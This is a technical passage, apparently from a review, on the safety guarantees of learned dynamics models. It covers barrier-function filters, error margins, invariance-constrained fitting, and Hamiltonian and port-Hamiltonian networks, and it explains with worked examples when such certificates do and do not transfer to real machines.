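Wu and colleagues made this kind of compromise in the set-based filter that got a simulated quadrotor and its hanging load through a gate in all five attempts. Their encoder compresses 16 state variables to eight, and three barriers in this latent space cover vertical clearance, lateral clearance and the energy of the swinging load. The filter carries measurement uncertainty through the encoder by enclosing the possible states in a *zonotope*, a many-sided shape that is easy to pass through linear maps, and enlarging the shape where the network is nonlinear.

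The point-based filter, which evaluates only the estimated state, succeeded once. With a fixed margin of 0.031 subtracted from its barriers, it succeeded twice. In one failed run, the point-based filter last wrongly classified the state as safe at 0.52 seconds. It then detected the danger too late to steer away, and the load hit the gate at 1.32 seconds.

The comparison is weaker evidence about fixed margins in general. The value of 0.031 was the average effect of measurement uncertainty over all three barriers. This is less than half the average for vertical clearance and about five times the average for swing energy. A fixed margin of 0.094, the largest effect in any evaluation, would have covered every recorded case, but the researchers did not test one. The comparison also used only five scenarios, and the point-based filter failed in the easiest one but succeeded in a harder one.

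These flights do not show that the certificate transfers. The zonotope covers only uncertainty about the current state, so errors in the latent model need a separate allowance of at least $L\gamma$. Wu and colleagues based this allowance on the 99.5th percentile of held-out errors. They then measured the difference between the two routes to the next latent state at 547 steps near the gate and found a maximum of 2.46.

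| Barrier | Average effect of measurement uncertainty | Allowance for model error in the filter | Allowance needed for the largest recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical clearance | 0.070 | 0.36 | 2.69 |
| Lateral clearance | 0.017 | 0.16 | 1.64 |
| Swing energy | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The allowances are too small by factors of about seven to ten, leaving formal margins of −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67. The error of 2.46 is the largest in a sample, so the true worst case may be larger. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to extreme swings of the load at the edge of the training data. Their filter calculated the effect of each input from the simulator's known equations instead of the learned model, so the test could not expose an error like the reversed input.

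### A transfer that holds

Preciado gives an example in which the margin does cover the model error. The certificate is a *contraction metric*, a way of measuring distance under which neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. It certifies a form of stability instead of a safe set, but it also has a margin that model error can use up. The condition contains the Jacobian of the dynamics, so the model needs accurate derivatives as well as accurate velocities. If the velocity error is at most $\delta_0$ and the Jacobian error at most $\delta_1$, the certificate transfers when its margin $\eta$ satisfies

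$$\eta > \mu\,\delta_0 + 2b\,\delta_1 ,$$

where $b$ bounds the size of the metric and $\mu$ bounds how fast it changes from place to place.

For the test, Preciado fitted a quadratic model to 300 noiseless samples from a two-variable polynomial system, then trained a metric for the fitted model. The margin was 0.0050. The error in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, used up most of the margin (0.0041) and the velocity error used up 0.0006, which left about 5%. The certificate therefore holds for the real system too.

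The fit had a root-mean-square error of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$, but the bound on the true velocity error was $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The training data contained positions, and the regression estimated each velocity from the positions slightly before and after the sample. For this system, the estimated velocities are an exact quadratic function of the state with slightly wrong coefficients, which the regression recovered almost perfectly. Held-out data processed in the same way would have shown the same tiny error, so a margin based on a percentile of the held-out errors would have been far too small.

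Preciado could calculate the true errors only because the real equations were known. The paper states that a small fitting error on finite data does not provide the necessary bounds. The guarantee also applies only while trajectories stay inside the region Preciado checked, and some trajectories leave it. Within that region, the margin can be quite conservative. In a separate test with an artificial model error, the contraction condition still held at every sampled state when the error was four times the guaranteed limit.

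### Proving that a model's orbit exists

If the true equations are known, it is also possible to check one feature of the model instead of bounding its error everywhere. Loh and Mireles James (2026), in *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, look for a periodic orbit in a fitted model and then try to prove that the original equations have one nearby. A periodic orbit is a forward invariant set, so a successful proof shows that one of the model's invariant sets has a counterpart in the original system.

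One of their systems is the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on the value 17 time units earlier. They recorded a single quantity over time, fitted polynomial models to six delayed copies of it, and found a candidate orbit with a period of about 46.7. They then froze this candidate and constructed a map whose fixed points are periodic solutions of the original equation. A true solution lies within distance $r$ of the candidate if the map contracts distances in that neighbourhood and

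$$Y + q\,r + \tfrac12\,C r^2 < r .$$

Here $Y$ bounds how far the map moves the candidate, $q$ bounds the contraction factor at the candidate, and $C$ bounds how quickly that factor changes nearby. For $r = 0.0006$, the three terms are about 0.00042, 0.00004 and 0.00009. Their sum, 0.00055, is less than $r$, so the proof succeeds without using the original equation to correct the orbit.

Loh and Mireles James obtained a similar result for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, where the true orbit lies within 0.00001 of the candidate. The learned model in that case was fitted to exact derivatives of a simplified version of the equation. When they used time series from simulated sensors instead, adding sensors improved the candidates up to about 24 sensors. With more than that, the fitted models became unstable because the data no longer determined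 how quickly the finest ripples die out.

A model can produce a correct orbit and still be unreliable elsewhere. Simulations of the model that produced the final Mackey–Glass orbit left the plausible range after about 58 time units from one starting point and about 3 from another. The proof also does not establish whether the orbit is stable. If it is unstable, a small disturbance can carry the system away from it, so the orbit alone is a poor safe set. A failed proof is inconclusive, because the estimates may be too coarse. The method suits a fast substitute for a known simulator, but it can't validate a model of a robot whose equations are unknown.

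### What random noise does not test

Some filters work well without a proven error bound. Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones in the ground-vehicle filter of *V-OCBF* raised the share of safe runs only from 98.3% to 99.5%. Random control noise in the paper's robustness test also reduced safety only mildly. These results are evidence that small, irregular errors need not ruin a filter.

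A steady error can push the system much further past the safety boundary than a random error with the same maximum size. Suppose a filter always chooses the input that satisfies the model's condition with equality, with $\alpha = 2$ and a tick of 0.02. If an error lowers the rate of change of $h$ by a constant 0.1, $h$ settles at −0.05. If the error is instead drawn independently at each tick from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, $h$ fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.004. The steady error pushes the system about twelve times as far past the boundary as a typical random fluctuation.

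Noise on the control input also disturbs the system only in directions that the input can affect. The vehicle in *V-OCBF* moves at a fixed speed, and its only input is the turning rate. Noise on that input can't reproduce an error in forward speed, like the one in the slippery region where Cao and Bansal's simulated car hit an obstacle. *V-OCBF* states that its barrier is not a verified certificate and that its training does not prepare it for worst-case model errors. A harder test would apply a constant error in the direction that lowers $h$ fastest, as Lutkus and colleagues did when their disturbance pushed one car straight toward the other.

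## Learning models that keep a chosen set invariant

A margin deals with model error after the fit. Engineers can also intervene during the fit and allow only models under which a chosen set is forward invariant. Training then solves

$$\min_{p \in S}\ \sum_i \big\| p(x_i) - y_i \big\|^2 ,$$

where the $x_i$ are recorded states, the $y_i$ are measured velocities, and $S$ contains only models that keep the set invariant. Every model that training can return then comes with a certificate. A true constraint can improve the model a great deal, but the certificate itself is no evidence that the real system keeps the set invariant.

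### Known facts as constraints

*Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2020) uses the term *side information* for anything an engineer knows about a system besides its recorded trajectories. Its first example shows why the trajectories may not be enough. The real system circles the origin, with $\dot x_1 = -x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = x_1$, and the only recorded trajectory is one lap at radius 1. A model that adds $(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)\,x$ to the velocity fits this lap perfectly, because the extra term is zero at radius 1. Under that model, a state that starts at radius 1.01 diverges to infinity in about two time units, less than a third of the time the real system takes to complete a lap.

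Their main example is a disease that spreads between men and women. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the infected shares of the two groups, the true equations are

$$\dot x_1 = -0.05\,x_1 + 0.1\,(1-x_1)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.05\,x_2 + 0.1\,(1-x_2)\,x_1 .$$

A share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the unit square must be forward invariant. By Nagumo's condition, the velocity must not point outward on any of the four edges. For example, on the edge where no women are infected, $p_2(r, 0)$ must be at least 0 for every share $r$ of infected men between 0 and 1.

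That is an infinite number of inequalities, and a single identity can replace them:

$$p_2(r, 0) = (1 - r)\,a(r) + r\,b(r) ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are sums of squares of polynomials. Neither product can be negative between 0 and 1, so the identity proves the inequality. For the true equations $p_2(r, 0) = 0.1\,r$, and the choice $a = 0$, $b = 0.1$ works.

A computer can search for such polynomials because a quadratic $c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x^2$ is a sum of squares exactly when the matrix

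$$\begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_1/2 \\ c_1/2 & c_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalue. A *semidefinite program* is an optimisation problem with linear equations and matrix conditions of this kind. The model's coefficients enter the identity linearly, so the solver fits the model and finds the proof of invariance in the same run. In these experiments each run took less than a second. With more variables or higher degrees, the identity is still a valid proof, but the programs grow and a true inequality may need polynomials of high degree.

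Ahmadi and El Khadir fitted cubic polynomials to 20 slightly noisy measurements from one trajectory. The unconstrained fit reproduced that trajectory but differed greatly from the true dynamics on the rest of the square. They then used each fitted model to choose testing rates for an outbreak that began with 50% of men and 40% of women infected, and applied those rates to the true equations for 20 time units.

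| Facts imposed on the model | Men infected at the end | Women infected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| No infections arise when nobody is infected | 41% | 29% |
| The same, and the unit square is invariant | 31% | 12% |
| The same, and more infections in one group speed up infection in the other | 1% | 1% |
| True equations | 0% | 0% |

Invariance helped, but the last fact helped more. In a larger set of tests, which also covered the Lorenz system, side information lowered the test error in more than 90% of cases. The gain was largest for flexible models with little data. For a polynomial of degree 4 fitted to one noisy trajectory, side information cut the average velocity error from 1.57 million to 1,920, which is still too large for the model to be useful. For the simplest models with the most data and the least noise, it raised the error from 0.018 to 0.083.

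Ahmadi and El Khadir also prove that an invariance constraint does not limit how accurate a polynomial model can become if the set is convex with a non-empty interior and the real system keeps it invariant. A polynomial model can then satisfy the constraint and follow the real trajectories as closely as desired over any fixed time. The proof first adds a small pull toward a point inside the set, so that the velocity points inward by a positive margin along the whole boundary. It then approximates the adjusted system by a polynomial with an error smaller than that margin.

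When several constraints must hold at once, the theorem guarantees only that the polynomial satisfies them to within an arbitrarily small error. This error hardly matters for prediction, but it can invalidate a safety certificate that has no margin. The theorem also assumes that the real system satisfies the constraints, so its guarantee does not cover constraints that are false.

### Learning the shape of the set

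Engineers may know that a system settles into a repeating cycle without knowing the cycle's shape. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, learn the shape along with the dynamics. Their model computes a velocity in five steps:

1. An invertible network $\varphi$ maps the state $x$ to a latent state $z$.
2. A second network proposes a latent velocity $w(z)$.
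3. A correction makes every latent trajectory approach a simple target set, such as a circle.
4. On the target set itself, another correction removes any part of the velocity that leads out of the set.
5. The model converts the corrected velocity back to the original coordinates.

The network $\varphi$ bends the simple shape into whatever shape the data call for. The third step, which extends a 2019 method by Manek and Kolter for single resting points, uses a learned function $V$ that is zero on the target set and positive elsewhere. The model computes $\beta = \nabla V \cdot w + \alpha V$ and, wherever $\beta$ is positive, replaces $w$ with

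$$w - \frac{\beta}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\,\nabla V .$$

This makes $V$ shrink at exactly the rate $\alpha V$. Where $\beta$ is negative, $V$ already shrinks faster, so the velocity stays unchanged. The correction applies to any velocity the second network outputs, regardless of the training data.

The published formula for the fifth step wrongly applies $\varphi^{-1}$ to the latent velocity. Velocities change coordinates through the derivative of $\varphi$, so the step should multiply the latent velocity by the inverse of that derivative. For example, with $\varphi(x) = x + 1$ and latent velocity $-z$, the latent interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is invariant and corresponds to $x$ between −1.5 and −0.5. The published formula gives $\dot x = -x - 2$, which is −0.5 at the lower end, so the state leaves the interval. The correct formula gives $\dot x = -x - 1$, which keeps the state inside. The two formulas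 agree when $\varphi$ is linear, but a neural network generally is not, so the guarantee requires the corrected formula.

The experiments measured prediction accuracy, which can improve with or without the guarantee. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard system whose cycle has no simple formula, the model's long-term errors were much lower than those of the same networks without the corrections. A harder test used simulated flow past a cylinder, where vortices grow and then settle into a regular pattern. Takeishi and Kawahara compressed 89,351 measurements per snapshot to 26 numbers and trained only on the period before the flow reached its final cycle. Their model still predicted a plausible cycle, with a slight timing error, while a model without corrections and one built to settle at a single point failed.

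The training data did not contain the final cycle. The model predicted one because the researchers had built it into the architecture, which they could do because fluid dynamicists have long known that this flow ends in a cycle. The same architecture would have predicted permanent oscillation even for a flow that settled to rest.

### Changing the network while it runs

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, enforce invariance at every step of a simulation. A *neural ODE* is a differential equation $\dot x = f_\theta(x)$ whose right-hand side is a neural network with weights $\theta$. For a set described by $h \ge 0$, the method requires

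$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f_\theta(x) \ge -\alpha\,h(x) .$$

This is the usual barrier condition, but the unknowns are now the weights. If the last layer is linear, the condition is linear in that layer's weights, so a quadratic program can find the smallest change to the trained weights that satisfies the condition. The simulation uses the changed weights for that step. Weights in earlier layers enter the condition nonlinearly, so the method controls their rate of change instead, which makes the condition linear again. The method can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust an external input to the network.

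The program closely resembles a safety filter, but when the network is a dynamics model, changing its weights alters only the prediction, not the machine's commands.

In the first experiment, a neural ODE had to follow a spiral while avoiding certain regions. The ordinary network entered them, and $h$ fell as low as −0.031. All eight constrained versions stayed out and had lower errors, 0.39 to 0.44 compared with 0.51 for the ordinary network. Constraining six weights in the last layer roughly doubled the computing time, and constraining 100 weights in a hidden layer increased it 19-fold.

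Xiao and colleagues also modelled two simulated walking robots with 17 state variables each. They set each variable's limits to its range in the dataset. The ordinary model's predictions broke these limits and the constrained model's did not, with about the same prediction error. But the dataset covers only states the robot has already been in. If the robot later falls in a way that takes it outside these limits, the constrained model can't predict the fall.

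In a driving test with noisy laser measurements, the network steered the car, so constraining its output changed how the car drove. Across 100 test cases, the ordinary network broke the safety limit and the constrained one did not, while staying closer to the limit than two other safe methods. The safety guarantee relied on equations for the car's motion, so errors in those equations could invalidate it, as with any safety filter.

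### Erasing a real escape route

Suppose a system with one state variable must stay between 0 and 1, and its true dynamics are

$$\dot x = (x - 0.2)(x - 0.9) .$$

The state settles at 0.2 from any start below 0.9. If it starts above 0.9, it increases and leaves the safe set; from 0.95, it passes 1 after 0.9 time units. The logged samples are noise-free and evenly spaced over the interval, so a tenth of them lie above 0.9, where the state is moving toward the boundary. An ordinary quadratic fit recovers the equation exactly, including the outward velocity of 0.08 at $x = 1$.

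Now fit a quadratic subject to the constraint that the interval is invariant, which requires a velocity of at most zero at $x = 1$. The best such fit is approximately

$$\dot x = 0.733\,(x - 0.209)(x - 1) .$$

The point that separates safe starts from unsafe ones has moved from 0.9 to the edge of the interval, at 1. In the model, every start below 1 settles near 0.21, and the interval passes Nagumo's test. The constraint has turned a correct verdict of unsafe into a false verdict of safe, even though the data clearly showed the escape.

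The price in accuracy is a root-mean-square error of 0.027, and a more flexible model pays less. For polynomials of degree $d$, the smallest possible error is

$$\frac{0.08}{d+1} ,$$

or 0.008 at degree 9, where the model accounts for 99% of the variance in the velocity. Xiao and colleagues' method would not even need a new fit. With $\alpha = 1$, it would leave a perfect model unchanged up to $x = 0.957$ and reduce the velocity only above that point, just enough to prevent the escape.

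The constrained model would have passed the invariance test whether or not the real system escapes, so passing is not evidence of either outcome. Xiao and colleagues prove that suitable weights can generally be found, because nothing limits the weights. A real machine has limited motors, so a search for a control barrier function can fail, and a successful search is therefore evidence about the machine's dynamics.

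The unconstrained fit provides evidence about whether the set is invariant. With 1,000 evenly spread measurements and noise of standard deviation 0.1, a quadratic fit would estimate the velocity at $x = 1$ as 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.0095, which almost rules out invariance. With a polynomial of degree 9, the standard error is 0.032, so the same data are only weak evidence against invariance. An engineer who plans to impose invariance should therefore first fit the model without it and check the velocity along the boundary. If the constrained and unconstrained fits disagree there, the constraint may be false.

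### What a false constraint cost in practice

Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, tested models built with Manek and Kolter's method, which forces every state to converge to one resting point. In the real systems, only states within a limited region, the *region of attraction*, converged to that point. (The stable-by-construction Koopman models that could not balance a pole had a similar flaw.) On one version of the Van der Pol system, run backward in time so that outer states diverge, the forced model had a mean relative trajectory error of 0.60, compared with 0.02 for a model that allowed for a limited region.

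On a model of two connected power generators, the forced model was more accurate, with a mean error of 0.075 compared with 0.162. A small change to the true velocities is enough to make every state in this system converge, so the false constraint barely reduced accuracy. The forced model still wrongly predicts convergence for every state that doesn't converge in reality. The mean errors cover only trajectories inside the learned region, where the false constraint does the least damage.

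Harting and colleagues guarantee that the resting point is stable but learn the extent of its region of attraction from data. They learn a function $V$ and build the dynamics so that the region where $V < 1$ is exactly the model's region of attraction. If a recorded trajectory starts inside this region and leaves it, a training penalty raises $V$ at the trajectory's starting point, which moves the boundary inward. Another penalty moves the boundary outward when a trajectory enters from outside. In the one-variable example, trajectories that start above 0.9 would move the boundary inward from 1.

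The boundary is exact for the model but only approximate for the real system. In the generator test, 3.3% of the states that the model labelled as convergent did not converge, which Harting and colleagues attribute to the finite number of trajectories. In the two Van der Pol tests, the shares were 0.7% and 0%. A method that used the true equations mislabelled no states as convergent, but it missed much more of the real region of convergence.

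### Knowledge and wishes

In the disease example, a constraint can encode either knowledge or the conclusion someone wants to prove. Requiring the unit square to be invariant encodes knowledge, because a share always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the disease. Suppose instead that a health agency hopes to prove that infections will stay below 40% without testing. It could require the model to keep a smaller square, from 0 to 0.4 in each direction, invariant. The solver would return a model that satisfies this constraint, with a proof. In reality, an outbreak at 40% in both groups grows at 0.4 percentage points per time unit and levels off at 50%. The recorded trajectory never enters the smaller square, so the data would do little to reveal the error.

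The true constraint proves nothing new either, since shares are already known to stay between 0 and 1. But it improves the model, which the agency can then use to investigate the 40% limit. If the smaller square is invariant under a model that was not constrained to keep it invariant, that is some evidence that the real system keeps it invariant too, and a valid bound on the model error can turn that evidence into a proof.

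Recent methods make it easier to build in facts of both kinds. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) fixes known resting points in a network so that training can't move them, and proves that such networks can still approximate any dynamics with those resting points. *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024) and its successor *ECO* (2025) add a correction that keeps every simulated trajectory of a chaotic system bounded. For the Lorenz system, boundedness follows from the equations, so the constraint is sound. Both methods also learn a region that is meant to enclose the attractor. The model's trajectories are guaranteed to end up in this region, but the real attractor could still extend beyond it. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, state that the guarantees for their energy-based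 sets likewise apply only to the learned model unless a bound on its mismatch with the real system is available.

### Checking every model that fits the data

An engineer can check whether every model compatible with the data keeps the set invariant, instead of choosing one model that does. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) does this using a bound on the measurement noise. Given that bound, the compatible models form a many-sided shape in the space of coefficients, and testing the set against the models at the corners is enough. In an example with two state variables, the shape had 667 corners, and the computation took about 1.3 seconds. The resulting set was large but smaller than the true maximum.

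In the one-variable system, suppose the data allow any velocity within 0.01 of the true one. The interval from 0 to 1 then fails, because every compatible velocity at $x = 1$ points outward. The interval from 0 to 0.88 passes, because every compatible velocity at its upper end points inward. Different data could have produced the opposite result, so the result is informative about the real system if the noise bound and the assumed form of the equations are correct.

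*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) starts from a prior probability distribution over models, updates it with the data, and certifies that a set is invariant with high probability. This approach generally cannot provide certainty, and if the prior gives too little weight to models in which the system leaves the set, the certificate can miss that possibility. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) constructs invariant sets from samples without fitting a model.

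The survey *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes that guarantees for sets learned from data usually concern the fraction of the set's volume that is correct, because guaranteeing that the whole set is invariant is much harder. In the one-variable system, 90% of the starts between 0 and 1 are safe, so a 90% guarantee would be true even though the system leaves the interval from every start above 0.9.

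## Learning models that preserve energy and other physical structure

Engineers often don't know an invariant set in advance, but they may know a law the machine obeys, such as conservation of energy. They can build that law into the model instead of forcing the model to keep a chosen set invariant. This removes one kind of error, the small false gains or losses of energy that add up over thousands of steps.

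### A frictionless oscillator

A weight on a frictionless spring has two state variables, its position $q$ and its momentum $p$ (mass times velocity). In suitable units, its energy is

$$H(q,p) = \tfrac12\,(q^2 + p^2) .$$

In a *Hamiltonian system*, the energy function $H$, known as the *Hamiltonian*, determines the motion:

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} .$$

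For the spring, this gives $\dot q = p$ and $\dot p = -q$. The energy stays constant because the two terms of $\dot H = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\dot q + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\dot p$ cancel. The state therefore circles the origin at a fixed radius, once every 6.28 time units. Every disc centered at the origin is forward invariant, as is every ring between two circles centered there. But a state on the boundary of one of these sets moves along the boundary rather than inward, so Nagumo's condition holds with no margin.

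Suppose the weight starts at radius 1 and must stay within 1.2 of the centre, so it is safe forever. A learned model predicts the state 0.1 time units ahead with the correct rotation but a radius 0.01% too large. Its one-step error is 0.0001, and the predicted energy grows by 0.02% per step. In the model, the closed orbit becomes an outward spiral, and no disc around the origin is invariant any more. The spiral passes 1.2 after 29 laps, so a safety check on the model wrongly finds the system unsafe.

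If the model makes the radius 0.01% too small at each step, its orbit spirals inward. Every disc is then invariant with a margin, and the false damping can hide a real danger. A push of size 0.001 in time with the oscillation raises the real radius by 0.0005 per time unit, so a weight that starts at rest passes a radius of 1.2 after about 2,400 time units. In the model, the damping balances the push at a radius of about 0.5, so the real system is wrongly judged safe.

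### Building conservation into the model

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski observed this kind of drift in an ordinary network and proposed a remedy in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). Their network outputs a single number, the learned energy $\hat H(q,p)$. The program differentiates it to get the velocities, which training compares with the data. The cancellation above works for any function, so the model conserves its own learned energy whatever its weights are. The overview *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022) gives an example in which an ordinary network's trajectory spirals inward, while the Hamiltonian network's trajectory traces an accurate circle.

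That guarantee is for continuous motion, while a computer takes steps. The simplest method adds the velocity times the step length $h$, which multiplies the oscillator's energy by $1 + h^2$. With $h = 0.1$, the energy grows by 1% per step even if the equations are exact. A better method updates the momentum first and then uses the new momentum to update the position:

$$p' = p - h\,q, \qquad q' = q + h\,p' .$$

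This conserves $q^2 + p^2 - h\,qp$ exactly, so with $h = 0.1$ the true energy stays within about 5% of a fixed value forever. The method is *symplectic*. With a single position and momentum, this means that it preserves area: a patch of starting states covers the same area after every step. In general, a map with derivative matrix $M$ is symplectic if

$$M^{\top} J M = J, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ -I & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

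*Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) explains that a symplectic method very nearly follows the exact motion determined by a slightly modified energy function. Symplectic maps preserve area, so they cannot produce the false outward spiral, which enlarges areas by 0.02% per step.

A model can also learn the step itself and be exactly symplectic. Each of the two updates above is a *shear*, which moves one variable by an amount that depends only on the other. Shears preserve area even if a neural network supplies that amount, as long as the amount is the gradient of a single function. Designers can therefore stack many learned shears. Chen and Tao (2021), in *Data-driven Prediction of General Hamiltonian Dynamics via Learning Exactly-Symplectic Maps*, instead learn a *generating function* and solve an equation involving it to find the next state. These designs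 restrict the derivatives at every state without fixing their values, whereas tangent matching copies particular derivatives from data.

### Errors over long horizons

Chen and Tao prove that exact symplecticity can keep errors from compounding. Their theorem applies to *integrable* systems, which have enough conserved quantities to make the motion a combination of regular oscillations. If the derivatives of the learned generating function are everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, then for almost all starting states

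$$\text{prediction error at time } t \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\,t \qquad \text{for } t \le 1/\varepsilon .$$

The error in the conserved quantities, which matters more for safety, stays below a constant times $\varepsilon$ over the same period. Without symplecticity, the bound grows exponentially, as Grönwall's does. The theorem assumes a worst-case error bound and a very smooth learned function, and it doesn't give the size of $C$.

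This result requires more than energy conservation. Chen and Tao's counterexample is $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = x$, which is Hamiltonian but pushes nearby states apart, so almost any constant error grows like $e^t$. A pole behaves this way near its upright balance point.

Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021), in *KAM Theory Meets Statistical Learning Theory*, study whether regular orbits persist in an imperfect Hamiltonian network. They treat the network as a slightly disturbed version of the real system and apply KAM theory, the theory of such disturbances. If the real system is integrable and meets a further technical condition, and the energy error is below some threshold everywhere, the model keeps a set of *invariant tori*, surfaces that regular orbits never leave. In a test, a network trained on 200 time steps of a wave equation reproduced the wave's return to its original shape after about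 980 steps. However, a torus can be used to certify only the states on it, and the theorem assumes the threshold without deriving its value.

A symplectic model can still fail badly if it isn't accurate enough. *Integrable building blocks for symplectic neural networks* (He, 2026) tested several exactly symplectic networks on a chain of 20 coupled oscillators, running each for 300 steps. The energy of one network built from shears drifted by 78%, and another network diverged in every run. Networks whose layers matched the form of the chain's nonlinearity kept the energy within 0.4%. A more flexible type predicted single steps well, but its energy error ranged from 5% to a factor of several hundred, depending on the random seed. The rollouts left the region covered by the training data, where symplecticity does not guarantee accuracy.

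### What explains the measured gains

Hamiltonian networks often predict better than ordinary ones, but better energy conservation does not seem to be the reason. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on simulated pendulums with several links, joined by either rods or springs. The Hamiltonian networks predicted better, but among models with equal prediction error, they violated conservation of the true energy as much as ordinary networks did. In both types of network, the violation grew roughly linearly with time. Penalising an ordinary network for breaking the symplectic condition gave no real benefit.

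Most of the gain came from building in the much simpler fact that velocity is the rate of change of position. When Gruver and colleagues built only this fact into an ordinary network, it had to learn just the accelerations, and it matched the Hamiltonian networks on many systems. The Hamiltonian networks still did better on systems described by joint angles, where the energy is easier to learn because its formula is simpler than that of the accelerations.

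These experiments explain prediction accuracy, but a safety certificate needs a limit on energy drift, and for that the Hamiltonian form does help. Gruver and colleagues argue that small errors in the gradient of the learned energy can add up to large errors in the energy itself. In a bounded region, that sum has a limit. If the gradient error is at most $\delta$ throughout a convex region of diameter $D$, the difference $\hat H - H$ varies by at most $\delta D$ across the region. The real system conserves $H$, so along a real trajectory

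$$\hat H(t) - \hat H(0) \;\le\; \delta D \quad \text{for all time.}$$

A real trajectory that starts with $\hat H \le c - \delta D$ therefore never leaves the set $\hat H \le c$, provided that set lies inside the region. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $D = 2.5$, the margin $\delta D$ is 0.025, small compared with the oscillator's energy of 0.72 at radius 1.2. An ordinary model with the same velocity error can gain energy indefinitely, as the false spiral does. Gruver and colleagues may have measured linear growth because their runs were too short to reach the limit, or because the gradient error was larger in states the training data didn't cover.

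### Energy as a barrier function

Most machines have friction and motors. A *port-Hamiltonian* model adds both:

$$\dot x = \big[J(x) - R(x)\big]\,\nabla H(x) + G(x)\,u .$$

The matrix $J$ is antisymmetric ($J^\top = -J$) and only moves energy between variables. The matrix $R$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so it can only remove energy. The inputs $u$ act through $G$ and can add or remove it. The energy therefore changes at the rate

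$$\dot H = -\nabla H^\top R\,\nabla H + \nabla H^\top G\,u .$$

Betteti and colleagues turn this balance into a safety certificate. They take a *sublevel set*, the states around an energy minimum with $H \le c$, and use $c - H$ as the barrier function. The set is forward invariant if friction removes energy at least as fast as the input can add it at every point of the boundary. The largest input size that the certificate tolerates is

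$$\rho = \min_{H(x) = c}\ \frac{\nabla H^\top R\,\nabla H}{\|G^\top \nabla H\|} ,$$

where the minimum leaves out points at which the input can't change the energy. The gradient must not vanish on the boundary, and the energy must rise far from the origin so that the set is bounded. Betteti and colleagues ensure the latter with a quadratic term that outweighs the rest of the network at large distances, while still allowing several energy minima.

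Suppose the oscillator has friction of strength 0.5 on both variables and an input that pushes on the momentum. On the circle of radius 1, friction removes energy at a rate of 0.5 and the input adds it at a rate of at most $|u|$, so $\rho = 0.5$. If the model's velocity may be wrong by up to 0.1 in any direction, the tolerated input drops to 0.4.

Ordinary friction acts only on the momentum, so $\rho$ is zero. Near a turning point the weight barely moves, so friction removes almost no energy. At $p = 0.1$, for example, a push of 0.1 adds energy at a rate of 0.01, while friction removes only 0.005. The circle is therefore not invariant under small pushes, although a slightly tilted ellipse would be. This makes the condition on friction a strict one, and the physical energy of a machine may be a poor barrier function.

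### A proof about the model and a proof about the drone

In tests by Betteti and colleagues, their model had an error of 0.048 on a simulated weight that moves between two energy minima, compared with 0.254 for an earlier port-Hamiltonian network. On a three-link pendulum, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.051 for the best competitor. It was somewhat less accurate than the best published models on two standard benchmarks, an electronic circuit and an electric drive.

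The tolerated input in the two-minimum system was 0.4, on a scale where inputs in the validation data typically have size 1. The earlier network tolerated only 0.0005. The simulated friction acts only on momentum, so the exact physical energy would give a tolerated input of zero. A larger $\rho$ can therefore mean that the learned energy is a better barrier function for its model, but it isn't evidence that the model is more faithful.

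The hardest test used recorded flights of a very small four-rotor drone with 12 state variables. Over 0.5 seconds, the structured model's error was 12.5, compared with 13.7 for an unstructured network. Over 5 seconds, ten times the length of the training segments, the errors were 369 and 1,364. In one run, the unstructured model's prediction left the certified region after about 2 seconds, while the structured model's stayed inside. On a flight pattern absent from the training data, the structured model was less accurate over the first half second, with about three times the unstructured model's error in the worst of four reported comparisons. Over longer runs, its error levelled off while the unstructured model's kept growing.

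The predictions are good, but the drone model's safety certificate probably doesn't apply to the validation flights. It covers inputs up to size 0.06, while the validation inputs, with four rotors, have a root-mean-square size of 2 on the same scale, so the limit is about 3% of a typical input. The researchers also estimated $\rho$ from sampled boundary points, which can miss the weakest point, and they state that sampling is not an exhaustive proof.

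Even a complete proof about this model would not hold for the drone. The certified region is bounded in every variable, including altitude, and the model stays inside it forever under any small enough constant input. But a real drone whose rotors turn slightly too slowly sinks until it hits the ground. Any valid bound on the model error would therefore exceed the certificate's margin somewhere on the boundary, and the region would correctly fail the conditions of the robust version of the theorem.

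### When the assumed structure is false

Suppose the real oscillator draws energy from outside, as a fluttering aircraft wing does from the air, and its radius grows by 0.01% per step. The best linear symplectic fit is a pure rotation, because the constraint that prevented a false spiral also rules out this real one. The fit's one-step error is again only 0.0001. Every disc is invariant under the fitted model, but the real system's radius passes 1.2 after 29 laps.

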